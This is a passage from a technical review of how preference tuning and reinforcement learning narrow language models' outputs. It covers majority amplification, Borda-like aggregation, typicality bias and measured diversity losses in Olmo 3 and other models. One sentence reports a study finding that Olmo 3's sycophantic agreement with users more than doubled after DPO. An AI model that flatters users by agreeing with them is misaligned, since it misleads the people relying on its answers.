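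where $\bar r$ is the weighted average of the rewards. The right-hand side is the best policy for $\bar r$. So tuning one model on averaged rewards and multiplying separately tuned models lead to the same place.

The identity requires the same reference model, the same β and weights that sum to one. If β differed, a group whose model had a smaller β would have a sharper policy and more influence on the pool than its rewards warrant. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the identity without fixing the sum of the weights. In that version, if a developer adds up the rewards of $n$ groups instead of averaging them, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-n}\prod_i\pi_i$. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, this is the product of experts, with its extra sharpness. The condition on the reference model is easier to relax. *KL-Regularized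 RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted penalty for straying from several reference models is equivalent to a penalty for straying from their multiplicative pool.

The moderate pair from the previous section illustrates the identity. Suppose those two policies came from tuning at β = 0.1, starting from a reference model that gave all three answers equal probability. The supporters' model gave "for" 60%, the middle 35% and "against" 5%, so the supporters must value the middle answer 0.054 less than "for", and "against" 0.248 less. The opponents' rewards are the mirror image. Averaged over the two camps, each side's answer is 0.124 below a camp's favourite, and the middle is only 0.054 below. Dividing the gap of 0.070 by β gives 0.70, so tuning on the average reward makes the middle $e^{0.70}$, or about 2, times as likely as either side's answer. The middle therefore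 gets half the probability, as it did in the pool.

With two equal, opposed camps and an indifferent reference model, the middle answer wins whenever people give it a reward above the midpoint between the rewards for their own side's answer and the other side's. β affects only how much the winning answer wins by. If the same rewards went through tuning at β = 0.01, the moderate pair's middle answer would rise from 50% to 99.8%. The entrenched pair valued the middle no more than the other side's answer, so a smaller β would reduce its share to almost nothing.

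*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the identity into a method. The researchers tuned versions of Llama 2 for single goals, such as the quality or the faithfulness of a summary, then multiplied the models' next-word probabilities during generation, using whatever weights a user wanted. This would match a model retrained on the averaged reward if every model were exactly at its optimum and the method multiplied the probabilities of whole answers instead of single words. In practice, it generally did somewhat better than retraining at summarization, and worse when the goals were harmlessness and humour. Both discrepancies are reasons not to expect trained models to match the formula exactly. The paper also shows that the geometric average comes from the KL penalty, and that other penalties lead to other ways of averaging the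 policies.

Almost all real preference data consists of picks, but raters could in principle give probabilities that can be averaged directly. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider asking each rater for a set of probabilities over the candidate answers instead of a single pick. They assume the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets of answers and makes a rater's probability for an answer proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the rater's reward for that answer. Under that assumption, combining the probabilities is equivalent to combining the rewards, and a geometric average of the raters' probabilities corresponds to an ordinary average of their rewards.

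### From a majority to near-certainty

With only two answers, pooled picks fix the reward gap completely. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, the best-fitting gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing a logarithm by β is the same as raising the number inside it to the power 1/β, so tuning multiplies the reference odds by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. Slocum and colleagues write this as

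$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds in the raters' split to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one answer, β = 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into $4^{10}$, or about a million, to 1, so the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

The table applies the formula to other splits, assuming that the reference model starts out indifferent.

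| Raters preferring "for" | Tuned model says "for", β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the vote, so counting votes destroys the minority's share only when β is small. Slocum and colleagues argue that tuning would pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if nobody had a strong preference between them. For a 51–49 split, this holds at the bottom of their range of β but is overstated at the top, where the more popular synonym gets 60%. An exact tie would stay a tie at any β.

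The formula applies to taste as well as politics. If 60% of raters like bullet points in replies to a certain kind of request, 98% of the tuned model's replies use them. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. The tuned model would try constructions almost every time, wasting those attempts if only coordinates work.

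### When the middle wins an election

A question with two answers has no middle option, so majority amplification alone can't show whether tuning produces compromises. Testing that requires at least three answers, and the result then depends on how people rank the answers below their first choice.

Slocum and colleagues extend their formula to several answers by letting $p$ be the share of people who like an answer best. This works only if people's choices fit the Plackett-Luce model, and in a polarized public they don't. Suppose a city is asked about car-free streets, and the possible answers are "for", "against" and a middle position. 45% of people prefer "for", then the middle, then "against". Another 45% have the reverse order, and the remaining 10% put the middle first and split evenly on the other two. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each answer's share of first choices to the tenth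 power, which would leave the middle answer with less than one reply in a million. But raters compare answers in pairs. The middle beats "for" by 55% to 45%, because the "against" camp and the 10% who put the middle first all prefer it. It beats "against" by the same margin, and "for" and "against" tie. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these results put the middle 0.20 above both sides, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against each by 7.4. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, the tuned model gives the middle answer 7.4/9.4, or 79%, of its replies, though only 10% of people like it best.

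Now suppose the public consists only of the two opposed camps, with 60% for and 40% against. "For" beats each of the other answers 60–40, and the middle answer beats "against" 60–40. The fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, and the tuned model outputs "for" 93% of the time, the middle answer 6% and "against" 0.4%. This happens because there are more people at one end, not because anyone's ranking has become more extreme.

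So tuning concentrates probability on whichever answer wins the pooled comparisons, and that is a middle answer only for some groups of raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, provided that raters compare every pair equally often. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival a voter places below it. This orders candidates by the share of voters who prefer them to a rival, averaged over all rivals.

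At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest actual win rate must have the highest score.

A Borda winner needs to place well on most ballots but doesn't need to top many of them. A small change to the 60–40 electorate shows how much this favours compromises. The 60% keep their rankings, while the other 40% become more flexible and now rank the middle first, "against" second and "for" last.

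| Electorate | First choices | Average share of comparisons won | Tuned model's answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided, small centre | 45 / 10 / 45 | 47.5 / 55 / 47.5 | 11 / 79 / 11 |
| 60–40, opposed camps | 60 / 0 / 40 | 60 / 50 / 40 | 93 / 6 / 0.4 |
| 60–40, flexible minority | 60 / 40 / 0 | 60 / 70 / 20 | 5 / 95 / under 0.01 |

*All figures are percentages, in the order for / middle / against.*

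With a flexible minority, "for" is still the first choice of 60% of people and beats each rival 60–40. But the middle answer wins the Borda count because everybody ranks it above "against". Tuning then gives it 95% of the replies. This is probably the clearest case of the complaint that pooling preferences produces a consensus answer against the wishes of a majority.

However, the result is fragile. If raters never saw "against", which nobody likes best and which the tuned model almost never gives, the only comparison left would be between "for" and the middle answer, and "for" would get 98%. In a Borda count, losing candidates help decide who wins. For a chatbot, the candidates are the answers developers show raters, usually sampled from a model. "For" would also win if developers labelled each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, since most raters prefer it to each of the other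 answers. Two developers with the same raters could end up with opposite models without either choosing to favour or avoid compromise.

### What a pick leaves out

Suppose the two opposed camps, again 60% and 40%, like the middle answer nearly as much as their own side's. Each person values their favourite at 1, the middle at 0.9 and the other side's answer at 0, so the average rewards are 0.6 for "for", 0.9 for the middle and 0.4 for "against". A model tuned on these averages at β = 0.1 gives the middle answer 95% of the time. But if each rater simply picks the answer they value more, a choice of 1 over 0.9 is recorded the same way as a choice of 1 over 0. The recorded choices are therefore the same as before, and a model tuned on them at the same β answers "for" 93% of the time.

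Inconsistent choices can reveal some of the missing information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. If each person chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they would pick an answer with reward 1 over one with reward 0.9 only 52% of the time, and 0.9 over 0 about 71% of the time. The pooled choices would then favor the middle answer, and the tuned model would give it 94% probability, almost the same as with averaged rewards. Whether pooled choices act like an average or a head count therefore depends on how inconsistent raters are when their preferences are weak. Little is known about this, and it is worth measuring because much of the theory depends on it.

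Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always pick what they value more, no method can reliably recover average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, mildly annoys those users but matters enormously to the rest. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 to the poorer 20% and −1 to the other 80%, it is worth 1.2 per user on average. But 80% of users prefer replies that leave it out, so after tuning at β = 0.1 the chatbot would mention it about once in a million replies.

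Here the majority's taste overrides something a minority badly needs, so the result is not a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving extreme values less weight also limits what a small group with extreme preferences can impose on everyone else. When raters' valuations scatter in the same way around each answer's average, Borda counting and averaging rank the answers identically.

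### A taste for the familiar

The mechanisms described so far depend on raters disagreeing. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way tuning can narrow a model's answers, which would work just as well if all the raters were identical. Psychologists have long found that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, and believe it more readily. If raters' choices reflect this typicality bias, the fitted reward includes a bonus for predictable writing.

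The reference model's own probabilities are a convenient measure of how predictable a text is. Let $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ be the reward an answer deserves, and let α be the strength of the bias:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

In the formula for the best policy, $e^{r/\beta}$ now contains a factor of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which joins the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already in front:

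$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If two answers are equally good but the reference model gave one twice as often as the other, that answer becomes 64 times as likely as the other. If the reference model splits 50% "for", 30% middle and 20% "against", and all three answers are equally good, an exponent of 6 raises "for" to 95%. The bias favours whichever answer was already most common, which may or may not be a middle one.

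To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each answer was by its probability under two untuned models (Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5). The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49. In the matched pairs, an answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

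That is good evidence that the bias exists, at least in this dataset, but much weaker evidence for an exponent of 6. The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* explains that the fit used the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total log probability of the answer. For two answers of 200 tokens, the difference in totals is 200 times the difference in averages, so a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. At β = 0.1, that makes the exponent 1.03, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into about 2.04 to 1. The 64 to 1 figure illustrates the algebra and is not an estimate of the effect on chatbots' answers.

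The bias could still matter a great deal. Odds of 1.42 become odds of about 33 when tuning raises them to the tenth power. If the reference model gave a few predictable answers about as often as a great many unusual ones combined, the tuned model would then mostly give the predictable ones, such as a joke everyone has heard instead of any of the many new ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* also checked four preference datasets using five smaller untuned models. In roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, the model gave a higher probability to the answer the judges had preferred. In one of the datasets, the judge was GPT-4. The check didn't hold answer quality constant, and better answers may well be more predictable for good reasons.

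Typicality bias doesn't depend on disagreement, but disagreement may increase its effect. Suppose two equal camps have exactly opposite rewards for the content of an answer but share a mild preference for familiar prose. Averaging their rewards cancels the content preferences and fully preserves the one for familiar prose, so tuning acts only on phrasing. This follows from the algebra, but nobody has measured it. It would explain how pooling preferences could lead to generic writing without any shift toward the political middle.

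### A target with one peak

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) argues that when a tuned model repeats itself, the cause is usually the objective its developers chose rather than a training failure such as too little exploration. The paper shows that each training step pushes the model directly toward $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, better training only makes the model converge on that kind of answer sooner.

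They trace the single peak to two features of the odds formula. First, rewards enter through an exponential, so when β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in odds. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Second, when two answers have the same reward, tuning leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference model. Equal rewards are very common in training on maths or code, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. If the reference model produced one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, the tuned model will too. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change that ratio.

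Many researchers had hoped to fix this by swapping the two policies in the KL penalty, since this normally encourages a model to cover every possibility. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the swapped penalty also tends to define a target with a single peak under the usual settings. They propose changing the rewards instead, which is discussed later with other methods for preserving disagreement.

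This analysis does not depend on how many people supplied the preferences. One rater with consistent tastes would produce a single-peaked target, and so would a thousand who disagreed. Pooling helps determine which answer is at the peak, and the ratio of the reward gaps to β determines how narrow the peak is. Disagreement can widen the peak because it shrinks the reward gaps, which are large when raters are unanimous and zero when they are evenly divided.

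Even with a KL penalty, preference tuning can leave minority answers with almost no probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model could have given, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be one in a million, as it is for the minority answer in the 80–20 example, and someone who talks to the model a few times a day would almost certainly never see that answer.

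### How closely real training follows the formula

No developer trains a model all the way to $\pi^*$. Training stops after a fixed budget, or when quality on a held-out test begins to fall, and the model is then somewhere between the reference and the target. The reward model is a neural network fitted to a limited number of comparisons on many different prompts, so it doesn't reproduce each prompt's exact split either. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, which used DPO at β = 0.1, 30% to 40% of 128 attempts repeated an earlier solution, so the model was far from giving the same solution every time. This comparison is loose, because the formula doesn't reduce variety among solutions with equal scores. Still, the extreme percentages are best read as showing the direction in which training shifts a model, and the size of the shift has to be measured.

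Errors in the reward model can also make the problem worse than the formula implies. The reward model trained on majority labels from MultiPref was as confident about pairs that had split the raters as about other pairs, so tuning would treat a split pair as if nearly all raters had preferred the same response.

Some recipes drop the KL penalty, particularly for training models to reason. In theory, the best policy is then to give the highest-scoring answer every time, and if several answers tie, any mixture of them is equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training won't preserve such a mixture. In their simplified model, the push that training gives an answer is its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model says "for" 50% of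 the time, takes a middle position 30% of the time and says "against" 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. But "for" gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the middle position gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so "for" extends its lead because it started out more likely.

Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, which slightly overstates what their formula shows. If every answer had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change. The probabilities of equally good answers diverge only while worse answers still lower the average reward, and they diverge more slowly as the worse answers disappear. Random sampling adds its own drift, though, and in their test on a small grid with four equally good goals, GRPO, a standard method, put most of its probability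 on one goal. They say a KL penalty can counteract the collapse but needs careful tuning, and they list early stopping among the usual ways to limit it. Both leave more variety than optimizing the reward alone would.

Some sharpening is also desirable because it can filter out raters' errors, as a majority vote does on a jury. If the 37% disagreement rate that Slocum and colleagues give for HH-RLHF were all random error, and every pair were equally hard, each rater would pick the better answer about 76% of the time. A model that faithfully matched the raters would give the worse answer in nearly a quarter of its replies. Raising the odds to the tenth power would reduce that to about one in 77,000. In the maths experiments, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium problems, and more varied models overtook it only on hard problems, when they had many attempts.

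76% agreement caused by carelessness and 76% agreement caused by a real division of opinion look the same in the data, and tuning treats them the same way. When opinion is close, the choice of raters also matters a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers and found that the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A shift from 51–49 to 49–51 in support for an answer hardly changes an average, but at β = 0.01 it reduces how often the tuned model gives that answer from 98% to 2%.

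Recording only the winner can also hide that nobody minded the loser. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, the three answers won majority acceptance on 79, 80 and 73 of the 107 prompts. Counting one winner per prompt turned this near-tie into 57, 36 and 14 wins. The answer listed first won most often even though the second had more acceptances overall, possibly because of how the researchers broke ties. If everyone finds two answers acceptable and 55% slightly prefer one, tuning at β = 0.1 gives that one 88% of the replies, even though the data contain no objection to the other.

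## How much diversity is lost in training, and at which stage

Researchers find out how far real training moves a model towards the best policy by collecting many answers to the same prompts before and after each stage and comparing how varied they are.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that the same study found no meaningful difference when the task was following instructions. Later results are just as mixed, partly because of how diversity is measured.

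### Measuring variety

Calculating the entropy figures for the car-free streets question requires someone to sort every answer by position. This is slow with hundreds of thousands of answers, so most researchers use automatic measures.

The most common measure of diversity uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Averaging 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt gives an embedding distance, which is zero when the answers are identical.

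The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. For $K$ answers, it takes the $K \times K$ table of similarities, divides it by $K$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to one:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated. It is an entropy converted to a count, just as the invented public's entropy of 1.03 nats converts to 2.8 equally common answers.

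Embedding distance and the Vendi score are poor measures of how much a model's positions vary. Suppose a model answers the car-free streets question 16 times, eight times for and eight times against, with the same wording each time it takes a side. The two wordings might have a similarity of 0.8, since both discuss the same buses, shops and parking. The embedding distance is then 0.11 and the Vendi score 1.4. A second model argues "for" all 16 times, but in different words, with a similarity of 0.88 between any two answers. Its embedding distance is 0.12 and its Vendi score 1.9, both higher than for the model that splits evenly.

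A third measure uses a classifier to estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability that one implies the other and the probability that they contradict each other. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the two probabilities, so it is 0 when all the answers imply each other, 1 when they are unrelated and above 1 when contradiction is more common than agreement. This measure would distinguish answers for a position from answers against it, but it would also give a higher score to a model that gets its facts wrong in several different ways. The classifier compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, then the second with the second, so the order of the points can affect the score.

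Counting distinct word sequences measures only variety in wording. For multiple-choice questions, a simpler measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same. For the invented public, it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Like entropy, these measures cannot detect answers moving toward the middle.

### Three ways of training Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most complete breakdown by stage. It uses Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. The researchers tested 13 of these copies, all with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from school maths to story writing. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times.

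All 13 copies descend from one untuned base model. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line to answer directly. Both go through supervised tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Another set of models, RL-Zero, skips the first two stages and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

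| Line | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

*Average embedding distance over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's.*

The average distance fell from 0.32 to about 0.12 in both lines, and the effective number of outputs fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Wording, however, often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so someone who counted only phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

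The Think and Instruct lines are less independent than they appear in the table. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model that had just lost 62% of its variety. Retraining on examples from a wider set of sources restored a median 40% of the lost variety, which left the 38% loss. DPO then removed some of the restored variety, whereas the Think line had little left for it to remove.

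RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, but its models were less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. RL-Zero kept this much variety even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty to preserve it. Training stopped long before the models settled on a single best answer, and most of the 15 tasks had little to do with what the rewards measured. The loss was much larger where the reward applied directly. On GSM8K, the last stage of the Instruct line alone removed 37% of the base model's variety.

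Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at the same fairly low sampling temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. The base model's developers recommend a higher temperature, so the comparison probably understates how varied the base model's outputs normally are.

They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that this didn't restore variety on any of the tasks, but their figures for summaries don't fit that conclusion. On Reddit posts, switching off the reasoning doubled the final model's embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may come mostly from bad ones. On prompts about contested topics, the distance barely changed.

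### Who chose between the answers

Olmo 3's preference data didn't come from people, so the DPO column doesn't measure how much diversity is lost by pooling people's preferences.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the preference data for the Think line was made. The developers had Qwen3 32B and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B answer the same 200,000 prompts, and they always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred, without comparing the two texts. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that even mediocre answers make useful training data when paired with worse ones. Its researchers read such pairs and found no single respect in which the larger model's answers were always better.

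The Instruct line used about 260,000 pairs, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down into 125,000 made by the same rule, 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The paper also found that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the DPO stage. Evidently, pairs that no human judged can considerably change how a model responds.

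So disagreement among human raters cannot have directly caused the 4% and 23% losses. A rule that always favours the larger model has the same effect as one rater with perfectly consistent taste. The later reinforcement learning didn't pool human choices either. Programs checked the maths, code and formatting, and another copy of Qwen3 32B scored each answer in open-ended chat.

Pooled human preferences could still have narrowed Olmo 3's outputs indirectly, through its supervised examples. Other language models wrote these examples, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of GPT, and developers had already tuned those models, in GPT-4's case partly on human choices. If pooling had made their outputs less varied, Olmo 3 could have learned to imitate that. The Olmo experiments can't rule this out or measure how much variety a model loses when people do supply the preference pairs. A direct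 test would tune the same model twice, once on one person's choices and once on the pooled choices of many people, with the same prompts and β. Karouzos and colleagues did not have two such models to compare.

### Models copy the spread of their examples

The Think line lost the most diversity at a stage that involves no preferences. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training examples. Only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million answers, so a model that learns to imitate them will give a narrow range of answers.

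*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the same explanation in two other model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The researchers had models of several sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Larger base models told more varied stories, while larger tuned models generally told less varied ones. In the researchers' own training runs, a closer fit to the supervised examples and a larger number of examples were both associated with less variety. That pattern makes sense if larger models are better at copying their examples, including how narrow those examples are.

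If so, training on varied examples should make a model more varied, and Skobelev and colleagues found that it does. They asked four small chat models to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups, and divided each model's collision probability by that of the real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as those of the people it imitates, and a higher ratio means they are more repetitive. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After supervised tuning on more than about 3,000 real survey answers, all four had median ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 on all three surveys.

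A theorem in the same paper explains why this has to happen eventually. If $p$ is the population's distribution of answers and $q$ the model's, their collision probabilities $C$ satisfy

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

Supervised tuning reduces the divergence on the right, so with enough data it closes the gap on the left. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the gap is at most 0.1. With too little data, the gap can widen at first. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, for example, began close to the human level of variety, but early tuning on the largest survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before it recovered.

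Models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of models' solutions to programming problems with that of human solutions that a judging system had accepted. The median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied. Some of Qwen's extra variety could be mistakes, because the models' programs only had to parse as Python, while the human ones had to work. But models can be too varied on questions of opinion too. A model that gave the three answers about car-free streets equally often would have a ratio of 0.88 against the invented public, because it would voice opposition a third of the time when only a fifth of residents are opposed. By the standard of distributional pluralism, that is an error, though a smaller one than always giving the same answer.

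### Mistakes, stories and contested questions

Some of the diversity a base model loses in tuning is undesirable because it comes from mistakes. If half the model's solutions to a maths problem are wrong in different ways, correcting them makes its answers more alike.

For six tasks with answers that a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. A drop in the second distance means that correct answers became more alike. This accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The share was 57% to 64% in maths, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Tuning therefore reduced variety among correct answers on some tasks, while on others it mostly removed errors.

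The lost variety had a practical use. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers to a problem and take the most frequent one. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's 16 solutions were nearly identical. The Think model was still far more accurate. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model worse.

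Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect answers. Out of 16 stories per prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and the tuned models about 2.6. A GPT model used as a judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues treat such judgments with caution because language models have known weaknesses in judging creative work. Even so, a margin that large suggests that many of the base model's stories were varied but poor. The tuned models are a better choice for a reader who wants one story, though probably not for a magazine that wants fifty.

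For contested topics, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries discuss values and controversies with chatbots. Both lines ended up 78% less diverse than the base model on these prompts. Karouzos and colleagues describe the loss on value-laden prompts as the steepest in the Think line. That is close to right, but the loss on very short news summaries (XSum) was 80%, and people rarely divide along political lines over how to summarize a news article. In their detailed figures, each stage's contribution also varied widely by task.

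| Share of the base model's variety left in the Instruct line | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Difficult requests from users (WildBench) | 39% | 36% | 35% |
| Stories | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 80% | 27% | 26% |

On contested topics, the model had lost most of its diversity before preference tuning began. DPO reduced diversity most in summaries, presumably because the model settled on one approved way of writing them. The average loss of 23% at the DPO stage is therefore a poor guide to how preference tuning affects the diversity of opinions.

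On PRISM, the Think and Instruct models are almost identical by embedding distance but differ on the contradiction measure. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model was expressing different positions or just being inconsistent, and none of their measures shows which positions had disappeared.

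### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared finished models with one another, whereas the studies so far compare a model with earlier versions of itself. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, chose 100 and had each model answer every request 50 times. The paper reports in detail on 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was nearly as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

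Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people choose between the answers in each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. The match was clearly worse for answers that divided the raters and for answers that people rated about equally good. If a reward model scores equally popular answers differently, tuning can push a language model toward the higher-scoring one, even though the average rater has no preference between them.

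That finding bears directly on pooling, but part of the drop is probably arithmetic. When raters split widely over an answer on a five-point scale, its average rating tends to fall near the middle, so divisive answers have similar averages and there is less variation for any score to match. Answers chosen because people rated them alike have the same problem. The most divisive groups were also small, since the top 2% of 750 answers is 15. The experiment is good evidence that reward models give unreliable scores when people are divided, but weaker evidence that division makes the scores less reliable than they are for other answers.

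Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined the claim that models give much the same answers, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Their main objection is that a similarity of 0.8 should not be judged against the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to unrelated requests, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

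After this correction, the models still repeat themselves more than a shared topic would explain. In the original data, 61% of same-request pairs were above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Neither team has a human baseline, so it is unknown how much of this repetition is specific to models. Time as a river is an old metaphor, and a few hundred people given the same prompt might use it very often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it when they began to suspect that a language model had written most of the responses.

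They also disputed that the original time metaphors formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Of 2,150 original answers, 90% used a river and only 3% used anything related to weaving, with the rest spread across rare metaphors such as thieves. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested on newer models, which made it an unusually favourable example. The two teams agree on the underlying measurement. The newer models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805, so the sameness persisted in a further generation of models.

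Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings raised the embedding measures of variety. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the two strongest rewordings. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Prompting therefore makes the most common answer less frequent, but there is less evidence that it produces new ones.

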